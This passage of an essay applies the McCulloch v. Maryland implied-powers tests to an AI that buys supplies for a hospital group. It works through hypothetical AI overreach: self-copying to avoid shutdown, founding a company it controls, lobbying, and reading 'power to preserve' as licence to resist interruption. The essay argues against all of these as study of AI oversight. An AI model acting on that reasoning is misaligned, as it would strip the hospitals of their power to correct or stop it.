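The tests give different results for the purchasing company, much as they did for the bank. The AI can already buy supplies, so Jefferson would find the company convenient but not necessary. Madison would object that it is a new legal person, which could own property, sign contracts and keep operating after the hospitals had withdrawn the AI's mandate. Hamilton would see an obvious relation between cheaper purchasing and a well-stocked hospital, and Marshall would add that nobody founds such a company for its own sake.

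Madison's objection is weaker in one respect than it was in 1791, because founding a company now usually requires a form and a fee rather than an act of a legislature. It matters more who would control the company. If the hospitals' board appointed its directors, founding it would be a fairly routine way to save money. If the AI ran the company and kept the savings in its own account, the AI would have an income that did not depend on the hospitals' budget. Taxation is a great power partly because it can free an agent from its principal in this way, so even under Marshall's test the AI should not infer a power to found a company of this second kind.

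Lobbying is harder to classify. Looser rules might well end a shortage, and Hamilton's basic criterion does not depend on how likely the government is to agree. Under his less precise guide, what matters is whether a measure relates more to the powers the principal granted or to those it kept, and the hospitals presumably kept the power to take political positions in their own name. Marshall might not have called lobbying plainly adapted to supplying a hospital, since it works only if officials change the law and a manufacturer then ships the drug. Madison distrusted such chains of steps. Later courts, which often asked only whether Congress had a rational basis, would probably have allowed lobbying.

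An AI copying itself is the most worrying case because the two permissive tests nearly allow it. An AI that nobody can switch off will have fewer interrupted deliveries, and Omohundro's 2013 page notes that spreading copies across different places makes the loss of any one of them less catastrophic. Since copying helps with the deliveries and nothing in the mandate forbids it, it meets Hamilton's basic criterion.

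Hamilton could exclude the copying only by applying his further criterion and treating the hospitals' right to stop their own agent as an existing right. Marshall would have to appeal to the spirit of the mandate, or to his view that great powers require an express grant. Both answers are sensible, since a mandate from the hospitals presupposes that they remain in charge, but they depend on the vaguest parts of the two tests. An AI that applied only the parts that are easy to state, such as whether the means helps and whether a rule forbids it, would conclude that it could make the copies.

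Jefferson's test is less reliable here than it looks, because its result can depend on how the AI's end is worded. Suppose the hospitals plan to switch the AI off on Friday. If it reads its end as "I must keep the hospitals supplied," copying itself becomes indispensable, because this AI has no other way to order anything on Saturday. If the end is that the hospitals have supplies, a human buyer can take over and copying is unnecessary. The strictest of the four tests could therefore permit the most dangerous act. Madison's test avoids this problem because he would refuse to imply so important a power, however badly the AI needed it.

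The hospitals could add a clear prohibition, which would settle the matter under every test. It should forbid the result and not just the technique. A ban on copying would not stop the AI from paying a company to run a similar program, much like the helper Omohundro imagined. A ban on any arrangement the hospitals cannot halt would cover both, while still allowing a harmless backup on the group's own servers, which involves copying but remains under the hospitals' control.

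### From creating to preserving

An AI looking for a justification could cite the statement in *McCulloch* that a power to create implies a power to preserve. It might reason that the hospitals created a supply service, that the service needs protection, and that protecting it includes preventing anyone from shutting it down.

Whether that reasoning works depends on whether the AI is more like Congress or the bank. If the AI is like Congress and the purchasing company is like the bank, the AI may have some power to protect the company from outsiders, as Congress protected the bank from Maryland. But the AI acts for the hospitals, as Congress acted for the people, so this comparison gives the AI no power against the hospitals. If the AI is like the bank, the hospitals are like Congress, and they hold the power to preserve the AI. They may also decline to use that power, as Congress did when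 it let the first bank's charter expire.

Marshall left the decision about the bank to Congress because everyone concerned was represented there. In the example, the hospitals' board answers for the patients, the staff and the budget, and the AI represents them only through the board.

Marshall comes closer to supporting the AI's case when he refuses to make Congress depend on state banks, since an AI that runs on the hospitals' servers and spends from their account also depends on others. But he was defending Congress's independence from the states. Congress still depended on the people, who could replace the whole House of Representatives every two years.

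The same applies to his remark that a supreme authority may "remove all obstacles to its action within its own sphere." In the example, the hospital group is the supreme authority, and the AI's refusal to stop would be one of the obstacles.

*McCulloch* does offer some support for resisting other people. If a thief with a stolen password orders the AI to cancel every delivery, the order comes from what Marshall called "a different hand," and the AI should not obey it. But an AI with a reason to continue might too readily decide that a genuine order was forged. It should therefore check a suspicious order with someone else at the hospitals and accept the answer, rather than make itself impossible to stop.

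### Marshall's reasons for trusting Congress

Some of Marshall's reasons for giving Congress so much freedom do not carry over to an AI. One was that the Constitution was meant "to endure for ages to come." The framers could see future emergencies only "dimly," he wrote, and should not try to provide for them with "immutable rules." The Constitution is also very hard to amend. An amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a reading that left out a useful means could deprive the country of it for decades.

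The hospitals can revise their mandate in an afternoon. If the AI reads it too narrowly and does not found the purchasing company, it can explain the advantages of doing so, and the board can add a sentence permitting it. Even the documents that govern whole families of models are easy to change. Reason (2026) reported Andy Hall's objection that Claude's constitution is not really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and "can rewrite it tomorrow." Hall was complaining that nobody outside the company can check it. But because Anthropic can rewrite the text, the model also does not need to supply powers that Anthropic forgot to include.

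Mowshowitz writes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is obviously too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances and people's ability to trust Claude will both change quickly. He also points out that it doesn't specify who has to approve changes. A mandate should specify this, because otherwise the AI may not know whose revision to accept.

An easily revised mandate also makes broad readings safer for most acts, because the hospitals can correct those readings too. If the AI hires an expensive courier, the board can tell it to stop and will have lost some money. The exception is acts that weaken the board's ability to correct the AI, such as the AI copying itself beyond the board's reach. Madison's advice to wait, in the *Speech in Congress Opposing the National Bank*, is better for such acts, and an AI can often follow it by sending a message and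 waiting an hour.

Marshall also trusted Congress because voters could remove its members. A supply AI is not elected, but like a hospital's purchasing manager, it answers to an employer who can dismiss it. Inferring freedom from interruption from the AI's mandate is therefore much harder to justify than inferring a choice of couriers, because it would remove the accountability that made it reasonable to let the AI choose its means.

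Dismissal is a weaker check than an election in one way. Elections come on a fixed date whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, but the hospitals will dismiss the AI only if somebody notices what it has done. The hospitals could give the mandate an end date, as Congress did with both bank charters. The AI would then need a new decision to continue, which would give the board an occasion to review its work.

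Marshall's remaining safeguard was the courts, which could strike down laws passed under a pretext. A developer could look for pretexts as Taft did, by examining how a measure works in practice. If the purchasing company buys few medical supplies and a great deal of computing power, its purpose probably isn't to supply hospitals.

But someone has to check the means an AI chooses, and by default AI agents do not face anything like a court. Luxi He and colleagues argue that legal systems control ambiguity with devices such as published appeals and binding precedents, while the usual methods of training a model on written principles have no comparable safeguards. They tried rewriting ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, and telling interpreters which method of interpretation to use. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, both remedies made a panel of interpreters significantly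 more consistent. That consistency would help people predict what an AI will do, but a panel could still agree on a reading that was much too broad.

Later review is less useful when an AI acts quickly. The judges in *McCulloch* had a single, public act of Congress to consider, but a supply AI might place thousands of orders before anyone examined one. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A court also can't recover a program that has spread to computers in several countries as easily as it can declare a law void.

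### The case for latitude

One of Marshall's reasons does apply to the AI. People who grant a power for their own benefit presumably want the agent to be able to use it well. The hospitals gave the AI its task because they wanted full shelves. If it refuses to use an ordinary method that nobody listed, patients may suffer because of a limit the hospitals never wanted.

The mandate's drafters could not have listed every method, a problem that Riedl and Desai find with AI agents generally. Suppose that a flood closes the regular distributor's warehouse at two in the morning, and one hospital has nine hours' supply of insulin left. Another distributor can deliver in four hours but charges 15 percent more. The mandate doesn't cover floods or second distributors. An AI that followed Jefferson's definition of "necessary" literally would first have to establish that no other source would do, and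 by then it might be too late to order.

Asking managers to approve every order would also be expensive. If the group places 2,000 orders a day and a manager needs two minutes to consider each one, the approvals would take about 67 hours a day and require more than eight full-time managers. People who approve that many requests will probably stop reading them, so the hospitals would get very little supervision for their money. If the AI asked only about the most unusual 1 percent of orders, the work would take 40 minutes a day.

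In deciding when to ask, the AI should consider both how much money is at stake and what the hospitals could still do if the AI is wrong. A $50,000 emergency order may be less worrying than a free account on a computer that the hospitals cannot reach. If the order wastes money, the hospitals can learn from it and set a lower limit, but the account might allow the AI to ignore that limit.

This would still leave the AI a great deal of freedom. He et al. note that lawmakers sometimes have good reason to choose a broad standard over a rigid rule, because a standard adapts better to events nobody predicted. But they add that a standard's value depends on the safeguards against misreading it. A hospital can safely let its AI choose among many more means if it keeps good logs, reviews unusual purchases and can stop the AI at any time.

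On the night of the flood, the AI should therefore buy the insulin from the second distributor and tell the manager on duty what it has done. A new purchasing company would not deliver any insulin that night, so if the shortage gives the AI a good argument for founding one, it can make that argument to the board in the morning.
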